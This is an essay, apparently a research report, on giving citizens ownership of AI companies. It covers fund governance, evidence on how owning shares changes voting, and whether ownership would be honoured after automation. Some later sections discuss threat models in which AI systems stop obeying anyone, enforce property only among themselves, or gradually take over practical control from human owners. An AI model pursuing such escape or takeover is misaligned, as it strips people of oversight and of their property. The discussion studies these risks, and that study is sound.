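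A fund that owned shares in listed AI companies would be easier to check. Anyone could calculate the value of its holdings from the published number of shares and their price, and an independent bank could hold the shares. Borrowing against the shares, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest for the American fund, would weaken this protection because it would produce cash, which is much harder to trace.

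### Rules, publicity and staggered terms

Alaska provides the best evidence for putting protections in a constitution. The state stopped following its dividend formula, which was set only by statute, but the fund's constitutionally protected principal has lasted through fifty years of budgets. A constitution could protect a fund's votes in the same way, for instance by forbidding the government to sell its voting shares or promise its votes to a company's board. This would be far harder to do nationally, because an amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. If a badly designed fund were written into the Constitution, correcting it would be almost as hard.

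Publishing a fund's votes is much easier. Norway's fund does so before most meetings, and other investors seem to follow it. This suggests that publishing votes helps the fund influence companies, but not that it protects the fund from politicians. The Sanders commission would publish its votes only quarterly, often after the meetings. Its yearly report on what its representatives did in boardrooms would leave out confidential company information, which could include the reasons for releasing a model or cutting thousands of jobs.

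The best-known international standard is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines that governments with sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008. They call for clear rules on deposits and withdrawals, independent management, yearly audits and a public explanation of how a fund uses its shareholder votes. Their main purpose was to reassure countries where the funds invested. Funds mostly assess their own compliance, and nobody can punish them for violating the principles. The drafting group included Equatorial Guinea, whose rulers had kept most of its oil money from the public. 1MDB never joined the forum that maintains the principles.

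Outside researchers also grade funds through Edwin Truman's scoreboard at the Peterson Institute, an American economics research centre, which since 2007 has covered questions such as whether funds publish audited accounts. Average scores have risen, which suggests that some funds respond to embarrassment or learn from others. But a fund can improve its score by publishing more without giving citizens any say in its decisions. Alaska's fund has scored near the top for years, but this did not save its dividend formula.

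Staggered terms are supposed to stop one leader from choosing a whole board. Alaska's governor appoints all six trustees of the Permanent Fund. Two are heads of state departments, and the other four serve staggered four-year terms. Governor Mike Dunleavy took office in December 2018, and three years later the trustees fired the fund's chief executive, Angela Rodell, without explanation. Alaska Public Media (2021) reported that the five trustees Dunleavy had appointed or reappointed voted to remove her, and the sixth voted against.

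Rodell called the firing retribution for opposing Dunleavy's plan to withdraw more from the fund than its rules allowed. An eight-month investigation found no credible evidence that Dunleavy was involved and described the process as deficient but legal, according to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Investigation finds Permanent Fund firing process 'deficient' but legal* (2022). Whatever the reason for the firing, staggered terms had delayed his appointees' control by less than three years. Such terms would delay an American president even less if he could fire commissioners at will.

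### Letting citizens choose

Citizens could elect the trustees. American public pension funds provide some evidence, because many have board members elected by workers and retirees. In 2018 the economists Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh compared pension funds' investments in private companies. Funds with more state officials on their boards earned less, partly because they made politically convenient investments, and their results were worse where the officials had received more donations from the finance industry. Funds with boards dominated by elected workers and retirees also did worse than others, but the gap was smaller and arose mainly because these board members had less financial experience.

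Elected trustees can therefore cost citizens some income, though hiring professional managers should limit the loss. Trustees can also lose their seats. In 2018 members of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, replaced the board's president with a police officer who thought the fund focused too much on social and environmental causes. Turnout was low, as it usually is in these elections, which makes them cheap to influence. An AI company worth $1 trillion could support friendly candidates with $100 million, or 0.01% of its value.

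A citizen jury is a randomly chosen group that studies a question before deciding, so nobody can campaign for a seat. In 2016 South Australia asked a jury of about 350 people whether to store other countries' nuclear waste, a plan whose supporters wanted to put some of the revenue into a state wealth fund. The premier favoured exploring the idea, but two-thirds of the jury rejected it, and he eventually dropped it. This suggests that ordinary people can resist both a government and the promise of money. But the jury only gave advice on a single question, and no large fund has let juries direct its votes for long enough to show how they would perform. Whoever chose a jury's questions and expert witnesses could also influence its answer.

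Dividing the shares among several funds would make it harder to capture them all. Sweden split much of its pension reserve among four funds with the same task in 2001, partly to limit political influence and encourage competition. It has since decided to merge some of its pension funds to save money. Separate funds would also be easier for a company to defeat in a shareholder vote. A single fund with half of an AI company's votes would beat the directors by 50 to 40 if four-fifths of the private shares supported the directors and the rest didn't vote. If five funds owned 10 percent each and the company persuaded one of them, the directors would win by 50 to 40.

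Voting directly on every company decision would demand too much of most people, as the low enrolment in Vanguard's programme suggests. Alaska's 1999 referendum better supports asking citizens a few important questions, such as whether to sell the fund's shares or change who receives the income. But citizens may vote to give up the fund's benefits. When Walker ran for governor again in 2026, he proposed ending the dividend in return for one payment of $10,000, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). The Juneau Independent adds that he would have asked the following year's dividend applicants to approve it. A retired couple might reasonably accept $20,000, but their grandchildren would lose the dividend without having voted on it.

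### Protection from politicians and from the public

In the FTC case, the Supreme Court's majority argued that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame and remove. Someone who disliked how a president used an AI fund could vote for a different president. If independent commissioners ran the fund, that voter might have to wait years for their terms to end and couldn't choose their replacements. Shielding commissioners from politicians would also shield those who ignored the public or grew too friendly with the companies.

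The conflict is smaller for some of a fund's work. Citizens gain nothing from influencing who holds the share certificates or audits the accounts, so a fund can shield those jobs from everyone's influence. But citizens need influence over how the fund votes its shares, because without it the fund gives them no leverage.

If citizens elect one of a fund's seven trustees each year, a company with no allies on the board would need at least four years to get a majority, which would give the public time to notice. But citizens who wanted the fund to oppose mass layoffs might also need four years, and an AI company could replace most of its customers' workers in that time.

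## How owning shares changes people's politics

Citizens who elected a fund's trustees, or voted their own AI shares, could use that power to slow job cuts or stop a dangerous model. They could also use it to push up the share price. Their choice would depend partly on whether owning shares changes what people want from companies and governments.

People who buy shares tend to be richer and friendlier to markets before they buy, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show whether owning shares changed their politics. The most useful studies look at people who got shares, or the chance to buy them, for reasons unrelated to their politics.

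### Shares handed out at random

In *Valuing Peace* (2018), Jha and Shayo describe an experiment they ran before Israel's March 2015 election. They randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian assets, or a voucher to buy some, worth about $50 or $100. Participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week for up to seven weeks, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. Jha and Shayo chose these rules to avoid the quick sales seen in Russia's voucher programme.

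The political questions came in separate surveys, so that participants wouldn't connect the investments with the election. In the control group, 36 percent voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks with the Palestinians, and 25 percent for left-wing parties, which supported them. The investments reduced the right's vote by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6. They still affected voting intentions a year later.

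The new owners don't seem to have voted only for their own profit. Peace talks tend to raise share prices, but about a third of the new owners had to cash out just before the election, and their votes changed at least as much as those of people who still held shares. A $50 stake also changed votes almost as much as a $100 one. Jha and Shayo think following the market led people to reconsider what the conflict cost the whole economy. The new owners' views on economic policy moved slightly to the right, if at all.

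Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, ran an experiment with 2,700 adults in England, most of whom had never invested in the stock market, and gave 1,560 of them £50 each to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions such as whether success reflects merit and how far people are responsible for their own fortunes, according to Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020). A draft of the study, *Markets and Preferences* (2017), also found more support for privatizing national insurance, which funds British state pensions.

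The Israeli and English results are compatible. Israel's left and right disagree mainly about the Palestinians, so an Israeli could vote for the left because of its position on peace while becoming slightly more conservative about the economy.

### Finland's accidental shareholders

*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) studied what happened when Finnish mutual companies, which belonged to their customers, were listed on the stock market. Tens of thousands of customers became shareholders without choosing to buy shares. In the published version, the vote share of right-of-centre parties rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas.

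The customers may also have felt richer or worried more about taxes. To test this, Kaustia and colleagues studied mutual companies that converted without listing their shares. They concluded that wealth and tax could not fully explain the change in votes. In an earlier draft, they suggested that owning listed shares drew people's attention to the political issues that affect shareholders.

The study compares areas, so it can't identify which residents changed their votes. But it covers real elections and shares that people could keep for years, so it is a closer guide to a citizens' share scheme than a six-week experiment.

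### Britain's privatization buyers

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government sold shares in several state companies, including British Telecom in 1984 and British Gas in 1986, and encouraged ordinary people to buy them. The number of individual shareholders in Britain rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million by the early 1990s.

A party can gain votes by turning voters into shareholders. In 2002 the economists Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti modelled a right-wing government that sells shares cheaply to middle-income voters, who would lose money if the left won and tried to take the companies' profits. Labour's 1987 manifesto gave British shareholders a similar worry by proposing to convert shares in British Telecom and British Gas into a new kind of security.

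People who bought privatization shares voted Conservative more than other people, but much of the gap existed before they bought. Anthony Heath and colleagues reached this conclusion in 1991, using interviews with the same voters at the 1983 and 1987 elections. Suppose 60 percent of buyers vote Conservative, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. If 58 percent of the buyers voted Conservative before the sale, the shares can explain only about 2 points of the 20-point gap. Other researchers have estimated a modest gain for the Conservatives, so the exact effect is uncertain, but most of the gap seems to come from who chose to buy.

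The new shareholders also didn't stop a later government from taxing the companies. In 1997 Labour won a landslide after promising a one-off tax on the privatized utilities, and the tax raised about £5.2 billion. Most small investors owned too little for the tax to cost them much, and as customers many of them resented the companies' profits and executive pay.

### Shareholders against the king

*Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha 2015) used data from 1,842 biographies to examine members of England's parliament during its struggle with Charles I in the 1640s. Companies that traded overseas were especially exposed to the king's decisions. In 1635, for instance, Charles licensed a competitor to the East India Company.

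Members who invested overseas may have disliked the king already. To account for this, Jha used the fact that a young man could not sign a binding contract for shares until he came of age. Whether companies were offering new shares when a member reached that age had nothing to do with his politics. Owning overseas shares made members more likely to support parliament's control of the government. In Blattman's summary of an earlier draft, the effect appeared mainly among those with no previous overseas interests.

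This is the most encouraging case for using ownership to build political power, because the shares helped build a coalition against an overbearing ruler. But these shareholders were members of parliament, who could vote on the laws that affected their investments. Most citizens would have far less influence over such laws or their own investments.

### A common stake or a higher share price

In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jha suggested that financial assets could align people's political interests and reduce resistance to beneficial reforms, though he added that researchers need to learn much more about how to use them this way. If he is right, citizens who all owned part of the AI industry would share an interest in how the country governed it and would defend that interest together.

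People who owned AI shares might instead oppose any rule that lowered the share price. *The Financialization of Policy Preferences* (Pagliari, Phillips and Young, 2018) found in three American datasets that people who owned financial assets were less supportive of strict financial regulation. This is only a correlation, and some of it probably reflects the kind of people who invest. But the English experiment and the Finnish votes point the same way, and differences in who invests can't easily explain those results.

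The history of the 1640s fits both readings. Members of parliament defended parliament's authority partly because the king threatened the profits from their shares. If parliament had threatened those profits instead, they might have leaned towards the king. Citizens who owned AI shares would have a reason to resist a government that tried to confiscate their shares, but also one that tried to regulate the companies.

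How much the share price should matter to a citizen depends on what else she has to lose. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and receives a $1,000 yearly dividend from AI shares. A proposed rule would slow the replacement of workers like her but cut the dividend by 10 percent, or $100. If losing her job would cost her a year's pay, the rule is worth having when

$50,000 × (reduction in her yearly risk of losing the job) > $100

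The rule therefore has to lower the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If she could find similar work within three months, she would lose only $12,500, and the rule would have to lower the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. Either way, she should support almost any rule that gave her real protection.

She might oppose it anyway. If her shares pay 5 percent a year, they are worth $20,000, and the rule could cut their price to $18,000. That $2,000 drop is roughly today's value of the $100 a year she would lose, so it isn't an additional loss. But she would see it on her account statement at once, whereas she might never know that the rule had saved her job. If share ownership changes votes by redirecting people's attention, as the Finnish study suggests, the visible drop could influence her vote more than the rule's net effect on her finances.

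A larger dividend changes the arithmetic too:

| Yearly dividend | Yearly pay | Yearly cost of the rule | Reduction in job risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $100 | 0.2 points |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | 2 points |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | 10 points |
| $50,000 | None | $5,000 | No job to protect |

A dividend generous enough to replace wages would therefore also give people the strongest reason to side with the companies.

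### Owners with no job to lose

Once the woman has lost her job for good, a rule that protects jobs only costs her money. She might still support it for her children's sake, or because she cares about people who still work, but neither she nor anyone else in her position would have a financial reason to. If a public fund held the shares, the government would also have an interest in high profits.

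A shareholder would still have a reason to support safety rules that guard against dangers that could ruin the companies. Suppose she lives on $50,000 a year in dividends, and a rule that costs her $5,000 a year makes a disastrous AI accident less likely. If the accident would end her dividends for 20 years, she would lose $1 million, so the rule is worth it to her if it lowers the yearly risk by more than half a percentage point.

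Equal ownership wouldn't make shareholders protect a minority. In Roemer's pollution example, everyone suffered the same harm. But suppose AI companies could add $500 to everyone's dividend by selling the police a system that mostly watched one percent of the population. The other 99 percent would gain financially, and owning equal shares would give them no reason to reject the sale.

We can't tell from the research how people would vote in this situation. The Israeli participants received roughly a day's average wage, and the people in all these studies lived in economies that still ran on human work. Because their shares were an extra, they could treat the share price as one concern among many.

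The closest evidence is Camp's working paper *Stability Pays Dividends*, which uses British survey data from 1999 to 2020. Camp finds that investing is linked to right-wing views only among people with relatively little in the market. As investments provide more of their income, people become more likely to support whichever party is in government. Camp explains this partly by suggesting that these investors want political stability to make up for the financial uncertainty they already face.

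If this held for a whole population living on AI dividends, voters would be slower to remove a bad government, and elections would give them less leverage over it. But people who live on investments today are often retired or rich, and displaced workers may not behave as they do. Parties would also adapt. If every voter owned AI shares, left-wing parties would promise to protect the dividend too, so ownership might change what parties offered more than which of them won.

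### Polls on public ownership of AI companies

Americans like the idea of a public stake when a pollster describes it briefly. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half the respondents learned that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, and the other half that it came from "a Senator":

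| | "A Senator" | Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| All adults in favour | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans in favour | 59% | 48% |

The five-point gap among all adults could be due to chance. When Sanders's name was left out, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents also supported the proposal, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

Support is probably less firm than these numbers suggest. Only 21 percent of those who didn't see Sanders's name strongly supported the transfer. Verasight asked the question on the day Sanders introduced his bill and the day after, before most people could have heard much argument about it. Respondents also had no option to say they were unsure. They did have that option on another question in the same survey, about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, and 35 percent chose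 it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, connects the result to layoffs in the technology industry and lists question wording as one reason to doubt it. The wording may matter a lot. When a CNBC poll reported by Opinion Today (2026) in July asked voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies, only 19 percent said yes, 49 percent said no, and 32 percent were undecided. That question covered companies in general, and the Trump administration was buying stakes at the time. Still, a fund "owned by the American public" evidently sounds better than one owned by the government, even though a presidential commission would run the Sanders fund.

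People may also care more about the money than about control. In another June poll, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could pick several AI policies from a list. The most popular choice, picked by 39.9 percent, was to tax AI and pay people a dividend.

In Verasight's survey on the stock transfer, 81 percent of respondents also wanted the government to be able to block an AI system that posed a risk. Many people therefore support both owning the companies and restraining them. But none of the respondents was yet receiving a dividend that blocking a model would reduce.

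## Whether ownership would be honoured once labour is not needed

Voters can create a scheme for sharing ownership of AI companies, but courts and police have to enforce it. If Larch's founder removed the 400 residents from the company's list of shareholders, they could sue. A judge could order him to restore them, and if he refused, officers could seize the company's money. For now, the judge and the officers work for a government that needs people like the residents as workers and taxpayers.

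If AI did that work, and much of the work of the police and the army, whoever commanded it could ignore the residents' claims with few consequences. This is the most serious objection to relying on ownership for power. The commander might be a president, the head of an AI company, or AI systems that no longer obeyed anyone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economists who expect capital owners to grow ever richer take it for granted that everyone will keep respecting property. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a property claim against a superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) similarly criticises economic models that change a few numbers but leave the structure of society unchanged.

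Owners could also lose their shares without an open seizure. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* points out that owners need records a court will believe, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. Most shareholders have no certificate, only an entry in a broker's computer. In the 1990s, Russian managers shut out unwanted shareholders by leaving them off the register. This danger is easier to reduce than a government's refusal to enforce the records, because several independent institutions could each keep a copy.

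### The fear of being next

Taking one group's property can make other owners fear for theirs. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. His main answer is that people elsewhere would fear losing their own property and stop working and investing. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Assadi said that Russia's industrial output fell by 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of the country's land and factories. The First World War and a civil war must have caused part of that fall.

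Assadi therefore wants AI systems to own property, so that they would lose something if property rights collapsed. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, recommends similar rights because they would let people and AI systems gain by trading. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people have no labour worth buying.

Filan objected that AI systems could rob only the owners who produced nothing, and everyone productive would still feel safe. Assadi replied that AI systems become obsolete too, so a system that expected a better one to replace it wouldn't want a rule that allowed the strong to rob the useless.

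This reply holds only if there are many AI systems of unequal ability, progress continues, and no system is strong enough to take everything by itself. Assadi accepts that a single dominant AI would have no such reason to hold back. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI systems could enforce property rights among themselves and leave people out, much as human law leaves out animals.

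The same fear could restrain a human ruler. A president who cancelled citizens' shares in OpenAI would alarm pension funds and billionaires who held the same kind of share. Giving citizens a separate class of shares that they couldn't sell would stop them from selling their votes for cash, but it would also let the president cancel their shares without touching anyone else's property.

### Rich owners who lost their power

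Mowshowitz says that stronger groups have often taken the property of people who were rich but powerless. England's monasteries, for example, owned by some estimates a quarter of the country's land in the 1530s, but they had no soldiers and few allies. Henry VIII closed more than 800 of them between 1536 and 1540 and took their property. The Crown later sold much of the land to nobles and gentry, who were well represented in Parliament. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary I restored the Pope's authority, Parliament insisted that the new owners keep what they had bought.

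*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, whose swords were no match for conscripts with rifles. Samurai families lived on stipends that took up roughly a third of the government's spending in the early 1870s. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends with bonds, which paid most families much less. Samurai from the Satsuma region rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. Many of the officials who ended the stipends came from samurai families.

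After independence in 1947, India's new government wanted more than 500 princes to let it absorb their states. In return, the constitution guaranteed them tax-free yearly payments. In 1970 the Supreme Court stopped Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government from ending the payments by executive order. She won a large majority in 1971, and that December parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments. The princes kept much of their private property, which they held under the same laws as other Indians.

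A court ruling doesn't protect owners if the government won't enforce it. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government didn't protect the Cherokee, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of them to move west. The government did this even though, Assadi argues, it also hurt the United States by making it harder for other tribes to trust American promises.

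An attack on one group's property doesn't always frighten everyone else. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast, and many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value. Other Americans could see that they wouldn't be targeted and kept investing.

Some of Britain's landed aristocrats kept their wealth after losing much of their political power. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, but the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Commenters on the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about whether such families are typical, since the ruined ones are harder to notice. The aristocrats held their land under the same laws as merchants and homeowners, so a government couldn't easily confiscate it without threatening many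 other people's property. It could still tax them, and after the Second World War it took up to 80 percent of the largest estates when their owners died.

These cases are too few to show how often weak owners lose their property. But they suggest that a citizen's share would be safer if powerful people held the same kind of share, and that a special government payment would be easier to cancel.

### Why workers got the vote instead of money

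The Indian princes traded away their leverage for a promise that was broken about twenty years later. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy around this problem. In 2000 they asked why nineteenth-century European elites gave poorer people the vote, and with it a say over taxes, instead of paying them not to revolt.

They answer that the threat of revolt was usually temporary. Workers might organise during a recession or after a lost war, but the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Workers who expected this wouldn't accept a promise of payment. The vote was more believable because it also gave them influence in years when revolt was unlikely.

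Suppose an elite can afford to pay each worker $1,000 a year, and a revolt would be worth $5,000 to each worker after its costs. Workers value a payment 10 percent less for every year they have to wait, so payments that began now and never stopped would be worth $10,000. But the elite will pay only in years when workers could revolt. If the chance of that in any later year is *q*, the promise is worth

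$1,000 + $9,000 × *q*

If workers could revolt in one year out of ten, the promise of payments would be worth $1,900 to them. They would prefer to revolt, so the elite would have to offer them the vote. If they could revolt every other year, the promise would be worth $5,500, and payments alone would prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, with its well-organised workers, built an early welfare state without first becoming a full democracy.

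Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found some support for the theory in 2014, when they showed that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico had offered a different explanation in 2004, arguing that many members of Britain's elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to spend money on public services instead of favours.

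Carvalho follows Acemoglu and Robinson in tracing Western welfare states to the fear of socialist revolution. He argues that AI could remove the elite's reason to keep public education or support a basic income. In his example, a robot army could make revolt pointless, so the elite would not need to offer payments or votes. He describes this as an unlikely worst case.

### Whether the stake has to come first

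This theory strongly supports creating public ownership while governments and companies still need people. Workers who can strike could demand shares, voting rights and legal protection for both.

Distributing AI shares early isn't enough, though. Nineteenth-century workers were still needed after they got the vote, which helped them defend it. People who got AI shares and then lost their jobs would have to defend the shares without that leverage.

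An early scheme could distract people from demanding something more lasting. In the example, a stake that paid $1,000 a year for ten years, until the elite cancelled it, would be worth about $6,500. Workers would prefer that to a revolt worth $5,000, even if they knew the payments would stop. The elite could use such a scheme to get through the years when workers were still able to revolt.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, are less worried about delaying redistribution. They argue that it should get easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to motivate them to work hard. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

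*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that rich countries already support many people whose work isn't in demand, especially the elderly. But elderly people vote, and most workers expect to be old one day. The owners of an automated economy might never expect to need a displaced worker's benefits.

Waiting to create a public stake in AI capital is therefore reasonable only for someone confident that elections will still decide who governs. Creating the stake too early could discourage some investment, but it could become impossible to create if the delay is too long.

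People could also use their present leverage to get control that doesn't depend on a future government's goodwill. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version in which citizens own machines with "kill switches" that let them stop production, as workers do by striking. Owners could then physically enforce a veto like the one in the bargaining example. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks are immense, since a hacker or an angry owner might cut off a hospital.

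A safer version might require data centres to get a new digital key every month from a body that citizens elect. No one person could then stop them. But inspectors would have to find any data centre built to run without the key, and a government that wanted to end the arrangement could call off the inspections.

### Keeping the shares and losing control

Courts could go on protecting every share, and people could still lose their power. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, assumes peace, the rule of law and human ownership of all capital at the start. The essay compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's wealth before the Industrial Revolution. The argument has five steps:

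1. **New kinds of capital become valuable.** Factories and railways overtook farmland, and computing power or AI systems could overtake what people own now.
2. **Owners can't buy a piece of every new business.** Much of the growth comes from new companies, and founders who need little outside money can keep most of the shares.
3. **Owners can't collect everything their capital earns.** A landlord who knew how much wheat a field would yield couldn't tell what a factory on it would earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the gain. AI systems that rented human-owned capital could build up savings in the same way.
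4. **The losses compound.** Newcomers invest what they have gained and take a larger part of the next round of growth.
5. **Managers know more than owners.** AI managers would also work faster than the people overseeing them and could coordinate with one another more easily.

The fourth step depends heavily on how much the owners lose in each round of growth. If their share of the economy shrank by 1 percent each round, they would still have half their original share after 69 rounds. If it halved each round, they would have about 3 percent of their original share after five. Beren thinks established owners probably capture less than half of new value. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, also rejects as "empirically untenable" a simple model in which whoever controls resources now controls what those resources produce.

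But wealth would pass out of human ownership only if AI systems could keep what they earned. If the law prevented that, the gains that today's owners missed would go to other people, such as founders. Assadi's proposal could therefore protect human property from seizure while shrinking its share of the economy. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems with property rights would end up with all the capital, even if they respected people's property.

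The fifth step could happen even if AI systems owned nothing. Suppose the residents have gained a majority of Larch's votes, and an AI system runs the company. It sets thousands of prices a day, writes the accounts and drafts plans for the directors to choose between. When the directors ask why the workshop in town is losing orders, the same system prepares the answer. The directors can replace the system, but they may need another AI system to judge whether the replacement is better. The residents still own their shares but direct less and less of what Larch does. Beren thinks people could lose practical control long before they lose most of the wealth.

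Some writers expect owners to stay in charge. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected people to keep owning the capital and to know what their AI systems were doing with it. One of the paper's authors replied that owners' knowledge is already patchy, and admitted knowing little about what their own shareholdings were doing. The critic accepted this but answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders' interests.

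Owners might also get more for their money. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that rich people now struggle to hire the best talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX easily beat it. If the best engineer were an AI system, anyone who could pay for the computing power could have a copy.

A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if developers could make AI systems both competitive and loyal. By analogy, an aristocrat whose factory managers cared only about his interests would have had little to fear from the Industrial Revolution.

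Even loyal AI would help large owners more than small ones. A founder with most of the votes could tell it what to do. Larch's 400 residents would first have to agree on instructions, and until the residents agreed, the company's AI might follow the directors.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions:

| Prediction | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Those who command AI stop honouring people's shares | They can run the economy and suppress revolt without other people's help, and they don't fear for their own property |
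| AI systems respect human property | Many different systems depend on the same property rights as people, and none can take everything alone |
| People's share of wealth shrinks under the rule of law | AI systems can keep their earnings, and people can't tax or buy enough of the new companies |
| Human owners stay in control | Courts keep enforcing ownership, and AI managers do what owners want |
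| Governments can safely redistribute after automation | Elections still decide who governs when few people work |

### New companies and companies that move

A public fund can lose influence even if it keeps all its shares. Suppose it owns half of an AI industry worth $14 trillion. If new companies worth $42 trillion appear and the fund owns no shares in them, its share of the industry falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

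Trammell and Patel report that private companies, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. Small investors generally can't buy into them. The Sanders bill would reach some of these companies by taking half of each one when its AI revenue passed $200 million. But it could miss companies based abroad, or a mining company that used AI throughout its business but sold only ore. A fund that received a small percentage of every large new company, whatever it sold, would keep up better.

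Shares have an advantage over taxes when companies move. Trammell and Ho note that a fund can still receive dividends and vote after a company moves abroad, while a government can tax only what stays within its reach. Automation could make such moves much faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return. Once a company had moved abroad, the fund's rights would depend partly on the courts of a country where its beneficiaries couldn't vote.

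### People in countries without AI companies

Most of the world's people already have this problem, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Trammell and Patel argue that automation would also remove the main way poor countries catch up. A poor country can now import machines and expertise that make its workers more productive. If machines didn't need workers, the country's income would depend mostly on the capital it already had. Natural resources wouldn't help much at first, since they bring in only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of them.

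Norway buys shares in American AI companies, and a poor country could do the same, but it would struggle to pay for them. Shares worth $1,000 for each of Kenya's roughly 55 million people would cost $55 billion, or around two-fifths of the country's annual GDP. If the shares paid a 1 percent dividend, each person would get $10 a year.

Foreign owners also depend on the goodwill of the government of the country where their assets are. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Kenya is unlikely to provoke a similar freeze, but it would have little recourse if a future American government stopped honouring foreigners' shares.

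A few countries have something AI companies need, so they could bargain for a stake now. The Netherlands has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Gulf states have energy and money for data centres. Countries without such an advantage could offer access to their customers, and would do better to negotiate together. Otherwise they might have to rely on something like the windfall clause, a company's promise to share very large profits. Such a promise could send money to a displaced Kenyan worker, but she would have no vote in the company that paid it or in the country whose courts had to enforce it.
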